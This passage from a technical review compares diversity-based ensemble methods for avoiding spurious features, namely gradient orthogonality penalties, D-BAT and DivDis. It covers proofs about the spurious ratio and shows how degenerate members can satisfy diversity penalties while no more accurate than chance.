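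On real photographs the gains were smaller. In one dataset, the training photographs show six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs show the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 models reached 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. But penalizing only the size of each model's gradient gave 67.0%, so much of this gain may have come from the dot-product penalty shrinking the gradients. On PACS, which tests whether models trained on three visual styles can recognize objects in a fourth, the best model averaged 84.2% with the penalty and 82.9% without it. Teney and colleagues used test data both to choose the models and, on the activity photographs, to set the diversity weight.

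### Orthogonal gradients with the same information

The method's weakness is that two members can have orthogonal input gradients and still rely on the same information. In images of digits, for example, much of the information is repeated across many pixels, so the members can use different pixels that carry the same information. Their gradients can also differ only along changes that never occur in real images.

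Adding a third input to the four-quadrant task gives a simple example of each. In each row below, the two members have orthogonal gradients, so the penalty is zero, but both reduce to $-x_2$, the horizontal boundary, on every real input.

| Third input | First member | Second member | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of $x_2$ | $-x_2$ | $-x_3$ | $(0,-1,0)$ and $(0,0,-1)$ |
| Always zero | $-x_2 + x_3$ | $-x_2 - x_3$ | $(0,-1,1)$ and $(0,-1,-1)$ |

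Input gradients are easier to make orthogonal when the input has more dimensions. In $D$ dimensions, two random directions have an average squared cosine of $1/D$, which is 0.5 for the four-quadrant task and 0.004 for a 16-by-16 image. At any point, up to $D$ ensemble members can have mutually orthogonal gradients.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) reports both problems on a new version of the four-block images. With the squared cosine penalty alone, each model depended on one or a few pixels. The best of eight models averaged 63.0% over the four test sets, barely above the 62.5% of models trained without a penalty. With the dot product, the average was 64.2%, well below the 73.7% eight models reached in the earlier experiment. The new experiment shrank the images more smoothly and used a smaller network, which may explain the difference.

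### Keeping gradients on the data manifold

Natural images occupy a lower-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel grids. Only the part of a gradient that points along this surface affects predictions on natural images. In the table above, the manifold is the plane $x_3 = x_2$ in the first row and $x_3 = 0$ in the second. Projecting the two members' gradients onto it makes them identical, which shows that the members are copies.

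Ross and colleagues had suggested comparing the projected gradients directly. When Teney and colleagues tried this in 2022, they could not get nonlinear networks to train well. They kept the squared cosine penalty on the full gradients and added a second penalty on the part of each gradient that points off the manifold:

$$\big\lVert \operatorname{proj}\big(\nabla f(x)\big) - \nabla f(x) \big\rVert^2.$$

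For the member $-x_2 + x_3$ in the second row, the projection of $(0,-1,1)$ is $(0,-1,0)$, so this penalty is 1. Dropping the $x_3$ term reduces the penalty to 0. But if both members drop $x_3$, their gradients become the same and the squared cosine rises to its maximum of 1. Lowering both penalties requires one member to depend on $x_1$.

The projection has to be learned from data. Teney and colleagues used either principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, or a variational autoencoder, a neural network that can represent a curved surface. They fitted both to unlabeled images from the training and test sets combined, which contained every combination of blocks. The repaired method therefore needs unlabeled images, ideally ones that resemble the shifted data, and so loses the main convenience of the original.

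After training, an optional step fine-tunes the models without either penalty. Only the model with the largest gradient at a pixel receives that pixel's original value, while the others receive random values from other images. This lets each model become more accurate without relying on the digit again. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, on each test set.

| Training | Models | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
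|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | – | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 | 85.5 |
| Squared cosine only | 1,024 | 99.5 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 | 71.9 |
| Dot product only | 128 | 98.7 | 84.9 | 71.6 | 61.5 | 79.2 |
| Squared cosine and manifold penalty | 8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 8 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 84.8 |

Eight models trained with the manifold penalty did better than 1,024 trained without it, and fine-tuning brought them close to the upper bound. Their gradients covered whole regions of a block instead of isolated pixels, although nothing in the network's design favored neighboring pixels.

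Teney and colleagues estimated that the manifold has about 24 dimensions, which limits how many members can be independent on it, and the method did stop working well beyond 24 models. Within that limit, larger sets learned finer details. A weakness remains, because two parts of a digit can vary separately in real images, so two members could each use a different part and satisfy both penalties while still relying on the digit.

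They trained 12 linear classifiers on the frozen features of an existing network, using Camelyon17's tissue images from different hospitals. A linear classifier's gradient is its weights, and here projecting the gradients directly did work. The best classifier's accuracy on the test hospital rose from 68.4% without penalties to 74.6% with orthogonal gradients, and to 81.6% when the gradients were also projected. The result depended heavily on the network that supplied the features. Across ten networks, the full method with fine-tuning gained between 0.9 and 15.1 points. The best classifier for one unfamiliar hospital was usually not the best for another, so a user would need some labels from each new hospital to choose a classifier.

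They also trained models to answer questions about photographs. On yes-or-no questions with uncommon answers, the accuracy of the best of three models rose from 66.5% to 72.5%, but only to 67.1% with the orthogonality penalty alone. With the full range of questions, accuracy on uncommon answers did not improve.

### Removing what the first member used

Orthogonality can also be built into the inputs, with no penalty to balance against the labels. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, do this in three steps:

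1. Train the first network normally.
2. Find the few directions in input space that dominate its first layer of weights.
3. Remove those directions from every input and train a second network on what is left.

If $P_\perp$ is the projection that removes the directions, the second member computes $f_2(P_\perp x)$. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to $x$ is $P_\perp \nabla f_2(P_\perp x)$, which has no component along the removed directions at any input. The first member's gradient always lies in the span of its first-layer weights, so the two gradients are orthogonal everywhere, except for any contribution from the first member's weaker directions, which the projection does not remove.

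A few directions in feature space can largely determine the first member's predictions. Morwani and colleagues represented each Waterbirds image by 2,048 features from a pretrained network. They kept the part of an image's features that lay along three directions and replaced the rest with the corresponding part of another image's features. The first member still predicted the original image's label 91.5% of the time, compared with 91.9% on unaltered images.

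The method provably separates rules in an idealized case with a very wide network. In this case, one input coordinate separates the classes linearly, the others need a more complex boundary, and all the coordinates are independent given the label. The first ensemble member then uses only the linearly separating coordinate, and the second uses only the others.

Real features are seldom independent in this way, and the two members stayed much more alike. Morwani and colleagues measured the share of the more accurate member's mistakes that the other member avoided. On Waterbirds, this share was 2.9% for independently trained members and 14.5% with the projection, so the two still made most of their mistakes on the same images. Within each class, the correlation between their outputs fell only from 0.997 to 0.938. The remaining 2,045 directions probably still contained much of the information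 in the three that the projection removed. Averaging the two members made predictions much more robust to random noise in the features, but robustness to noise does not show whether the second member still relies on a spurious feature.

Yunis applied a similar constraint to every layer and repeated it over many rounds. After each round, he recorded the top three directions of each weight matrix and trained a new network that could not use them. On the stacked digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the first networks ignored the photograph. In later rounds, swapping the photograph for one of the other class caused errors on more than 60% of images, so the networks had come to depend on it, but only after the constraint had blocked most of what could be read from the digit. With larger image networks, ensembles trained this way did no better than independently trained ones.

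### Pushing gradients apart for robustness

Other researchers have used gradients to protect ensembles from adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly to cause an error. Attackers often move the input along a gradient, so if two members' gradients are orthogonal, a small step that fools one should barely affect the other. According to *LOTOS* (2024), Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed this defense in 2019, and work in 2021 showed that misaligned gradients protect an ensemble only if they change slowly from one input to the next. This fits the first-order expansion, which is accurate only over smaller steps when gradients change quickly. *LOTOS* instead makes the corresponding layers of different members orthogonal to each other.

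Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles*, train members that repel one another according to how close their gradients are. They scale each gradient to length 1, because gradients shrink toward zero as a network becomes confident on its training data. For two scaled gradients $s$ and $s'$, the similarity is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2h}\sum_d \lambda_d\,(s_d - s'_d)^2\Big),$$

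where $d$ runs over the directions found by PCA, $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the training data along direction $d$, and $h$ adjusts the overall scale. The weights $\lambda_d$ concentrate the repulsion on directions in which real images vary, much as the manifold penalty does, but they come from the training images alone. If all the weights were equal, the similarity would be lowest for opposite gradients, as with the dot product.

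On CIFAR-10 photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions, the average of ten such members was 80.5% accurate, compared with 78.1% for independently trained members and 78.2% for local independence training. With equal weights in every direction, accuracy was 78.0%, so the gain came from taking the data's variation into account. On clean photographs, the method was slightly less accurate than independent training (96.1% versus 96.3%), and it took about three times as long to train.

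Averaging relies on ensemble members making unrelated errors, and Rubinstein and colleagues consider diversifying outputs a more direct way to achieve this than diversifying gradients. But members' outputs can't differ much at the training points, because they all have to fit the same labels. When Trinh and colleagues tested a method that pushes outputs apart at those points, accuracy on the corrupted photographs was 77.1%, lower than with independent training.

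## The three objectives compared on the same tasks

Pagliardini and colleagues developed D-BAT at the same time as Lee and colleagues developed DivDis, and each group commented on the other's work. In an appendix, Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure to use" for diversity.

### A dispute over mutual information

They point out that on the four-quadrant task, the horizontal and vertical boundaries give opposite predictions on every unlabeled point. The mutual information between the two sets of predictions is therefore at its maximum, so the penalty is as large for these two very different rules as for two copies of one rule.

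To confirm this, they fixed the first member at the horizontal boundary and tried second boundaries at every angle from horizontal to vertical, all of which fit the source labels. For each, they measured the disagreement rate and, with Lee and colleagues' code, the mutual information. Disagreement was highest for the vertical boundary, the intended rule, but mutual information was lowest for the diagonal, which matches neither rule.

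The result depends on where the unlabeled points lie. Pagliardini and colleagues sampled theirs only from the upper right and lower left quadrants, where the two rules always conflict. Lee and colleagues had spread theirs evenly over all four quadrants, so the rules conflict on only half of the points. The table gives both measures for each set of points, calculated for fully confident ensemble members. Angles run counterclockwise from the horizontal boundary, so the diagonal is at 45° and the vertical boundary at 90°.

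| Angle of second boundary | Disagreement, two quadrants | Mutual information, two quadrants | Disagreement, four quadrants | Mutual information, four quadrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0.69 | 0% | 0.69 |
| 27° | 25% | 0.13 | 12.5% | 0.32 |
| 45° | 50% | 0 | 25% | 0.13 |
| 63° | 75% | 0.13 | 37.5% | 0.03 |
| 90° | 100% | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |

When there are points in all four quadrants, mutual information is lowest for the vertical boundary, so the same test would not have revealed a problem with this objective.

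In both cases, disagreement keeps rising as the boundary turns toward the vertical. If every member had to fit all the source labels, maximizing disagreement would therefore find the intended rule with either set of points. But D-BAT only adds the source loss to the penalty, so it doesn't force members to fit every label. With points in all four quadrants, a boundary that turns past the vertical disagrees with the first member on even more points but gets some source labels wrong.

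### A proof for straight lines

The spurious ratio is 0 for Pagliardini and colleagues' points and 0.5 for Lee and colleagues'. Benoit and colleagues proved which boundary each penalty leads to at these two ratios. To compare only the penalties, they trained the ensemble members one at a time in both methods, using a version of DivDis they call DivDis-Seq. Each member's boundary is a straight line through the origin, the first member's boundary is horizontal, and every predicted probability is 0 or 1.

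For D-BAT's penalty, the proof goes as follows:

1. At a ratio of 0, all the unlabeled points lie in the upper right, where the first member predicts class 0, and the lower left, where it predicts class 1. The penalty is zero only if the second member predicts the opposite class in both quadrants.
2. Two boundaries do this: the vertical one, and the horizontal one with its classes swapped.
3. The swapped boundary gets every source label wrong and the vertical one gets every label right. The vertical boundary is therefore the optimum at any diversity weight.
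4. At a ratio of 0.5, there are also unlabeled points in the other two quadrants. The vertical boundary agrees with the first member there, and agreeing with certainty costs $-\log 0$, which is infinite. Only the swapped boundary avoids this cost, so it becomes the optimum.

The last step is weaker than the others because the source loss is usually logarithmic too. In that case, a wrong prediction made with certainty on a labeled point also has infinite loss, and the proof gives no way to compare the two infinite losses. Benoit and colleagues add that when predictions are less than certain, the result holds only if the diversity weight is large enough. This fits the earlier two-feature example, in which the source labels prevailed as long as the weight times the ratio stayed below 1.

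Taken literally, the proof also implies that D-BAT jumps to the swapped boundary as soon as the unlabeled distribution extends at all into the quadrants where the rules agree. With finite samples, Benoit and colleagues saw the boundary rotate gradually instead.

For mutual information, let $r$ be the spurious ratio, between 0 and 0.5:

1. The first member predicts each class on half of the unlabeled points, so mutual information is zero exactly when the second member disagrees with it on half of them.
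2. A boundary that fits the source labels can disagree with the first member only in the upper right and lower left. These quadrants hold a share $1-r$ of the points.
3. The second member must therefore disagree on a share $\frac{1}{2(1-r)}$ of the points in those two quadrants.
4. A boundary at an angle $\beta$ of at least 45° agrees with the first member on a triangle that covers $\tfrac{1}{2}\tan(90^\circ-\beta)$ of each of these quadrants. Setting this equal to the remaining share, $1-\frac{1}{2(1-r)}$, gives

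$$\beta(r) = 90^\circ - \arctan\!\left(\frac{1-2r}{1-r}\right).$$

With a ratio of 0.25 and 100 unlabeled points, the rules agree on 25 points and conflict on 75. Independence requires 50 disagreements, which is two thirds of the 75. This is the fraction in the formula, and its arctangent is about 34°, so the boundary settles at about 56°, closer to the diagonal than to the intended rule.

The table compares the two penalties. The last column gives the accuracy of the mutual information boundary on test points spread evenly over all four quadrants.

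| Spurious ratio | Disagreement penalty | Mutual information penalty | Accuracy with mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | vertical (intended) | 45° | 75% |
| 0.25 | past the vertical | 56° | 83% |
| 0.4 | further past the vertical | 72° | 92% |
| 0.5 | horizontal with classes swapped | vertical (intended) | 100% |

The two penalties fail in different ways. D-BAT's penalty conflicts with the source labels when the ratio is above 0, so a smaller diversity weight should help, at least for straight lines. Mutual information causes no such conflict, because the diagonal at a ratio of 0 fits every label and has no penalty. It therefore stays optimal at any weight, and the problem would not be detectable from source accuracy.

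Benoit and colleagues repeated the test with a small neural network instead of the straight lines. D-BAT found the intended rule only at a ratio of 0, and at 0.25 and 0.5 it misclassified some of the training data. DivDis-Seq found the intended rule at 0.5 and fit the labels throughout.

They have no proof for the original DivDis, which trains both heads at once. In their experiments with straight-line boundaries, it found both the horizontal and the vertical boundary at a ratio of 0.5 but missed the vertical one at 0. When neither head is fixed, a ratio of 0 leaves many optimal pairs, because any two boundaries with half of the unlabeled points between them are independent. Boundaries at 27° and 63° are one such pair, and neither is the intended rule.

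### The same pattern in images

For a more realistic test, Benoit and colleagues used the digits stacked on CIFAR-10 photographs or on images of clothing. They set the spurious ratio by choosing how many unlabeled images kept the pairing from the source data, and they tested on images paired at random. With a small convolutional network, D-BAT was most accurate at a ratio of 0, and both versions of DivDis were most accurate at 0.5. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other ratios. As the ratio rose from 0.5 to 1, making the unlabeled images more like the source data, every method became less accurate.

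Benoit and colleagues set the diversity weights high in these experiments, at 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis, to see what happens when training fully optimizes the penalties. The pattern stayed the same when they instead picked the best weight separately for each ratio, using labeled validation images with random pairings. They checked this because a weight of 5 overrides the labels in the two-feature example once the ratio passes 0.2, which could have explained D-BAT's decline. Larger weights generally gave higher accuracy, and training more members didn't remove the pattern either.

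The original papers' results suggest a smaller difference between the methods. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 73.3% for D-BAT on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with randomly paired unlabeled images (a ratio of about 0.5). Lee and colleagues reported just over 75% for DivDis on similar data. The comparison is loose because the setups differed, but D-BAT evidently can work reasonably well at the ratio that suits DivDis.

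The effect was also much weaker on CelebA, where Benoit and colleagues used hair color as the label and gender as the spurious feature. The table shows average test accuracy in percent.

| Penalty | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Benoit and colleagues stress that each method did best at its predicted ratio. But at a ratio of 0, where D-BAT should have a clear advantage, the two were practically equal. A user with this dataset could have chosen mutual information at either 0 or 0.5 without getting noticeably worse results. These are averages over all test images, however, and the differences could be larger in the groups where hair color and gender conflict.

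Rubinstein and colleagues compared the two penalties on ImageNet, where nobody has identified a single spurious rule. They trained five members with each penalty, using ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, as the unlabeled set. The table gives the best member's accuracy in percent. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are hard for standard networks.

| Training | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Lightly corrupted photographs |
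|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 37.9 | 44.7 | 75.6 |
| Five members with varied training settings | 38.5 | 45.4 | 77.4 |
| Five members with DivDis's penalty | 35.8 | 40.8 | 77.2 |
| Five members with D-BAT's penalty | 36.6 | 44.3 | 77.3 |

Neither penalty beat simply varying the training settings. Both lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R, the images on which the members were trained to disagree, possibly because both penalties push members to disagree too much when there are many classes. The ordinary network is right on 44.7% of ImageNet-R, so a perfect classifier would disagree with it on 55.3%. D-BAT's penalty is lowest at 100% disagreement, and two independent members that use 200 classes equally often would disagree on 99.5%.

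### Output penalties and gradient penalties

All the direct comparisons with the gradient penalty come from groups proposing a rival method. Lee and colleagues ran the most detailed one, on the four-block images. They compared DivDis with the results published by Teney and colleagues and with their own reimplementation, and they thank Teney for help reproducing the original experiments. The table shows the best member's percentage accuracy on each test set, where chance is 50%.

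| Penalty and members | Run by | Image width (pixels) | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, 8 separate networks | Teney and colleagues | 16 | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| Gradient, 96 separate networks | Teney and colleagues | 16 | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
| Gradient, 16 separate networks | Lee and colleagues | 16 | 99.7 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 78.2 |
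| Gradient, 16 members with shared layers | Lee and colleagues | 16 | 99.7 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.2 | 62.8 |
| Gradient, 16 separate networks | Lee and colleagues | 32 | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 | 62.8 |
| Mutual information, 4 heads | Lee and colleagues | 16 | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 | 73.5 |
| Mutual information, 4 heads | Lee and colleagues | 32 | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 | 72.9 |

On the original 16-pixel images, the gradient penalty did better than DivDis when it had enough separate networks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this for ensembles of up to 96 networks, and in their own run with 16, the gradient penalty averaged nearly 5 points more than DivDis. Its largest advantage was 11 points, on the house numbers (SVHN), and it was 7 points ahead on the cars and trucks, which DivDis hardly learned. But DivDis is much smaller, with about 3,500 parameters across its four heads and shared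 layers, compared with about 54,000 for 16 separate networks.

The gradient penalty stopped working when the members shared layers, and doubling the number of members to 32 made no difference. The penalty probably failed because the shared layers represented only the MNIST digit. The heads could then have different gradients by using different parts of the digit, so the penalty put little pressure on the shared layers to represent anything else. DivDis's heads would still make related predictions in that case, so its penalty would keep pushing the shared layers to represent another block.

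Doubling the image width had the same effect on the gradient penalty but hardly changed DivDis. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the number of input dimensions, which rises from 256 to 1,024 if each pixel counts as one. The extra dimensions make it easier to satisfy the gradient penalty without learning a new block. DivDis compares only the predictions, and there are two classes whatever the image size. (The best diversity weight for the gradient penalty may also change with image size, so a failure at one resolution doesn't prove that no weight would work.)

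DivDis had an important advantage in this comparison because it trained on unlabeled images in which the four blocks varied independently. Any two of the rules therefore agreed on half of the images, which is the best ratio for mutual information. The gradient penalty used only the source images, where all four blocks always match. Because the two methods had different information, we can't tell from these results which penalty is better when no such unlabeled set exists.

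Lee and colleagues also tried the gradient penalty on Waterbirds with complete correlation. With two members, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, slightly below the 34.8% of two independently trained members, while DivDis reached 82.4%. Two members is very few for this method, which Teney and colleagues tested with 8 to 96. Here too, only DivDis used images that break the correlation.

Pagliardini and colleagues ran a similar test on images of a 0 or 1 stacked above a 7 or 9, where each digit predicted the label. They trained two heads with the gradient penalty, either directly on the pixels or on top of a shared two-layer convolutional network. They measured accuracy on ordinary test images and on images with a random upper digit.

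No single setting of the gradient penalty gave good results on both ordinary images and images with a random upper digit. Compromise settings lowered the heads' accuracy on ordinary images without teaching them the lower digit well. Settings that kept ordinary accuracy close to 100% improved accuracy with a random upper digit only slightly. D-BAT's second member, which used unlabeled images from the test distribution, did well on both. Pagliardini and colleagues think the heads' gradients were orthogonal but encoded the same information, and they concede that more heads might have helped.

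Published results allow a rough comparison of all three penalties on Camelyon17. With unlabeled images from the validation hospital, DivDis reached 90.4% on the test hospital and D-BAT reached 88.8%, a difference within the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues quote 82.5% for the later version of the gradient method, which trained only linear classifiers on frozen features. The lower figure may be due to those features as much as to the penalty.

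### What a user would need to know

A user first needs to know whether the rules give different predictions on any of the available unlabeled inputs. If they don't, neither output penalty can distinguish between the rules. The original gradient penalty is still an option when the inputs are small and there are many separate networks.

Rubinstein and colleagues instead penalize agreement on difficult training examples. They weight the penalty on each training image by the ensemble's loss on it, divided by the square of the average loss in the batch. The division keeps the penalty weak early in training, when most predictions are still poor. Averaging five members' predictions gave 43.0% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 37.8% using D-BAT's penalty with ImageNet-R as the unlabeled set. This approach needs difficult training examples, and there may be very few when the easy rule is completely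 correlated with the labels.

If a suitable unlabeled set exists, the choice between the output penalties depends on the spurious ratio. When the first member has learned the spurious rule, the ratio equals that member's accuracy on the unlabeled set, since both are the share of inputs on which the spurious rule gives the intended label. Labeling 50 randomly sampled inputs is enough to estimate the ratio with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which easily separates 0 from 0.5. The inputs on which the heads disagree most, which DivDis uses to choose a head, would give a biased estimate.

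If accuracy is near 100%, either the first member already follows the intended rule or the rules almost never conflict on these inputs. In either case, a second member would add little on such inputs.

For ratios between 0 and 0.5, Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two penalties according to the estimated ratio. They did not test this, but the right mixture is easy to work out for two confident members that predict two classes equally often. Give the agreement rate a weight of $w$ and mutual information a weight of $1-w$. The spurious and intended rules disagree on a share $1-r$ of the inputs, and the mixture is lowest at exactly that disagreement rate when

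$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \log\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

At a ratio of 0.5, this gives $w = 0$, so the objective is pure mutual information. At 0.25, $w$ is 0.52, and at 0.1 it is 0.69. As the ratio approaches 0, $w$ approaches 1 and only the agreement rate remains. D-BAT's logarithmic penalty would need different weights. A matching disagreement rate does not guarantee the right rule, because many other functions disagree with the first member equally often.

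When the ratio is above 0.5, no mixture has its minimum at the correct disagreement rate, because the correct rules disagree on less than half of the inputs and every mixture has its minimum between 50% and 100% disagreement. Such ratios are likely common in practice, since new data often look mostly like old data.

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* uses images of faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them. In some of the unlabeled images, the word contradicts the expression. The share of these contradictory images is called the mix rate, which is 1 minus the spurious ratio. The benchmark averages performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, so algorithms score well only if they need few contradictory examples. According to the same post, which also compares DivDis with a method tuned for low mix rates, DivDis tends to work best at a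 mix rate of about 50%.

ACE, designed by Daniels and colleagues, lets the user set a lower bound on the mix rate, which determines how many inputs the members have to disagree on. With a bound of 20% and a batch of 100 unlabeled inputs, for example, the members would have to disagree on the 20 where they already differ most and could agree on the other 80 without penalty. Daniels and colleagues also offer a way to identify the mix rate without labels from the shifted data.

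The choice of bound still matters. On the four-quadrant task with a spurious ratio of 0.25, the true mix rate is 75%. With a bound of 50%, every boundary from 56° to the vertical disagrees with the horizontal one often enough, so the penalty doesn't determine which of them the second member learns. With a bound of 90%, even the vertical boundary disagrees too rarely, and the second member can meet the bound only by contradicting the first on points where the horizontal and vertical rules agree.

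## Members that disagree by being wrong

The diversity penalties measure only how much two members differ, so a member can satisfy a penalty by giving wrong answers on unlabeled inputs. This solution is degenerate because the member fits the source labels without learning another useful rule.

### Wrong members that satisfy a penalty

Suppose the first member has learned to tell cows from camels by the background. The unlabeled photographs come from a new camera that adds a slight tint, and they show each animal on each background equally often. The table compares the intended rule with three degenerate members.

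| Photograph | First member | Intended rule (animal) | Constant member | Reversing member | Arbitrary member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: cow on grass | cow | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Source: camel on sand | camel | camel | camel | camel | camel |
| Tinted: cow on grass | cow | cow | camel | camel | no pattern |
| Tinted: camel on sand | camel | camel | camel | cow | no pattern |
| Tinted: cow on sand | camel | cow | camel | cow | no pattern |
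| Tinted: camel on grass | cow | camel | camel | camel | no pattern |

The constant member predicts "camel" for every tinted photograph. Its mutual information with any other member is zero, so DivDis includes a class-frequency term to prevent constant predictions. D-BAT gives this member a high penalty because it agrees with the first member on every photograph of sand.

The reversing member detects the tint and then outputs the opposite of the label the background rule gives. It disagrees with the first member on every unlabeled photograph, which minimizes D-BAT's penalty.

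The arbitrary member has memorized a separate answer for each tinted photograph. A large enough network can produce any set of answers this way, including sets that satisfy either penalty. All three degenerate members are right on about half of the tinted photographs.

(Gradient penalties allow a different failure, in which members differ only in how they respond to changes that never occur in real images. The manifold penalty is meant to exclude it.)

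### Recognizing the dataset instead of learning a feature

Pagliardini and colleagues list the conditions for reversal among D-BAT's limitations. They write that it "fails to promote diverse representations" when telling the source data from the unlabeled data "is easier than learning to utilize diverse features." A badly chosen unlabeled set thus replaces the network's old shortcut with a new one. They also observed that larger networks find such shortcuts more easily.

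For two classes, let $t(x)$ be 1 if the member recognizes $x$ as coming from the unlabeled set and 0 otherwise. The reversing member is

$$h_2(x) = \begin{cases} h_1(x) & \text{if } t(x) = 0,\\ 1 - h_1(x) & \text{if } t(x) = 1.\end{cases}$$

A reversing member that predicts confidently and recognizes unlabeled inputs perfectly has zero source loss and zero D-BAT penalty. The intended rule agrees with the first member on a share $r$ of the unlabeled inputs, called the spurious ratio, and is penalized for each of these agreements. The reversing member therefore scores better than the intended rule under D-BAT's objective whenever $r$ is above 0.

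At a ratio of 0, the two members give identical predictions on the unlabeled set, so labels from that set cannot be used to distinguish them, and the reversing member appears to be 100% accurate. Its error shows only when the new camera photographs a cow on grass, which that member classifies as a camel.

A network can learn to tell two very similar datasets apart. In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022) trained a network to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from those in CIFAR-10v2, which other researchers built to match the original closely. Those researchers had reached only 52.9% accuracy on this task and took this as evidence that the two collections were nearly the same. Țifrea and colleagues reached 67% using 1,600 training images from each. Images from two hospitals probably differ more than these collections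 do. Discounting inputs that look like source data, as Mishra and Liu do, offers no protection when the two sets are easy to separate.

D-BAT's results on stacked images suggest that its members do not always take the shortcut. A member that reversed the digit rule on every unlabeled image would score about 50% on test images with random pairings. D-BAT's second member scored much higher when the unlabeled images contained the same digits and objects as the source images and were therefore hard to tell apart from them. When the unlabeled images came from other classes, accuracy fell close to chance on photographs, as expected if the member took the shortcut. It stayed high on clothing, so recognizable images do not always cause a failure.

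### A member that defeats mutual information

The mutual information penalty of Lee and colleagues is as high for a member that always reverses the first member's answer as for one that always copies it. A slightly more complicated member avoids this penalty. It reverses the first member's answer only on images that don't look like source data and are brighter than average, and copies it on all others.

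Suppose the member recognizes every unlabeled image, half of these images are bright, and brightness is independent of the background and the animal. If the first member predicts each class half the time, the unlabeled images divide as follows.

| First member | Image | Second member | Share of unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | bright | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | dark | 1 | 25% |
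| 1 | bright | 0 | 25% |

Each combination of predictions occurs on a quarter of the images, so the two members' predictions are independent and have zero mutual information. The second member also fits every source label and predicts each class half the time, which satisfies the class-frequency term with an even prior.

But it has learned nothing useful about the animals. It is right on a share $r$ of the dark images and $1-r$ of the bright ones, so its average accuracy over the two groups is 50% at any spurious ratio.

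The construction still works if some unlabeled images look exactly like source data. If a quarter of the unlabeled images do, the member has to reverse its answer on two thirds of the rest to reach the 50% disagreement that independence requires.

Any other irrelevant property that divides the images in the right proportion could replace brightness. One head could use brightness, another contrast, and a third whether the animal faces left. If these properties are unrelated, the heads are independent of one another and of the first member, so the ensemble has no penalty.

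Training might not find such a member, because the member has to detect the background, the brightness and the source of the image, and then combine them in a way that is usually hard for networks to learn. The intended rule may well be simpler. At a ratio of 0.5, the intended rule also has zero mutual information with the first member, so the penalty does not favor either solution, but at other ratios it favors the brightness member. On Waterbirds, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, which a member that is right half the time could not do.

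### Many diverse labelings, none better than chance

Benoit and colleagues asked what diversity guarantees when members can label the unlabeled inputs in any way at all. Their Proposition 2 shows that even a very large ensemble may contain no member better than a coin flip. For $N$ unlabeled inputs and two classes, there are $2N-1$ labelings that satisfy two conditions:

- any two of the labelings agree on at most half of the inputs;
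- none of them is correct on more than half of the inputs.

For example, take four inputs whose true labels are 1111. The proposition promises seven labelings.

| Labeling | Correct inputs |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 of 4 |
| 1100 | 2 of 4 |
| 0011 | 2 of 4 |
| 1010 | 2 of 4 |
| 0101 | 2 of 4 |
| 1001 | 2 of 4 |
| 0110 | 2 of 4 |

Opposite labelings, such as 1100 and 0011, agree on no inputs. All other pairs agree on exactly two. For instance, 1100 and 1010 match in the first and last places. An oracle that always picked the best of the seven members would get only 50%.

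These seven exclude even labelings that are nearly right. The labeling 1110 is correct on three inputs, but it matches 1100 in three places, so it is too similar to join the ensemble. Only 1111, the correct labeling, could join.

The general proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of $2N$ binary strings of length $N$ in which any two strings differ in at least $N/2$ places. For $N=4$, it consists of the seven labelings above and 1111. The proof has four steps:

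1. Pick any string in the code and find the places where it differs from the true labels.
2. Flip those places in every string. Two strings that differed in some place still differ there, and two that matched still match, so the number of differences between any two strings stays the same.
3. The chosen string now equals the true labels. Every other string differs from it in at least $N/2$ places and is therefore correct on at most half of the inputs.
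4. Remove the true labels, which leaves $2N-1$ strings.

The code exists when $N$ is a power of two, a condition missing from the proposition. With three inputs, for example, no five labelings differ enough from one another. With 1,024 inputs, an ensemble could have 2,047 diverse members and still do no better than chance. Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result when the number of classes is prime. With three classes and nine inputs, there can be 26 labelings such that any two agree on at most a third of the inputs and none is correct on more than a third.

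Both output penalties allow members that disagree by being wrong. D-BAT's penalty favors members that disagree on every input, such as 1100 and 0011 in the example. DivDis's penalty favors members that are pairwise independent and predict both classes equally often, such as 1100, 1010 and 1001.

Members like these can also make it harder to identify the best member from a few labels. A member that is right half the time has a 4% chance of getting at least 12 of 16 randomly chosen inputs right, and 12 is the average score of a member with 75% accuracy. If 20 such half-right members make independent errors, there is a 54% chance that at least one does this well.

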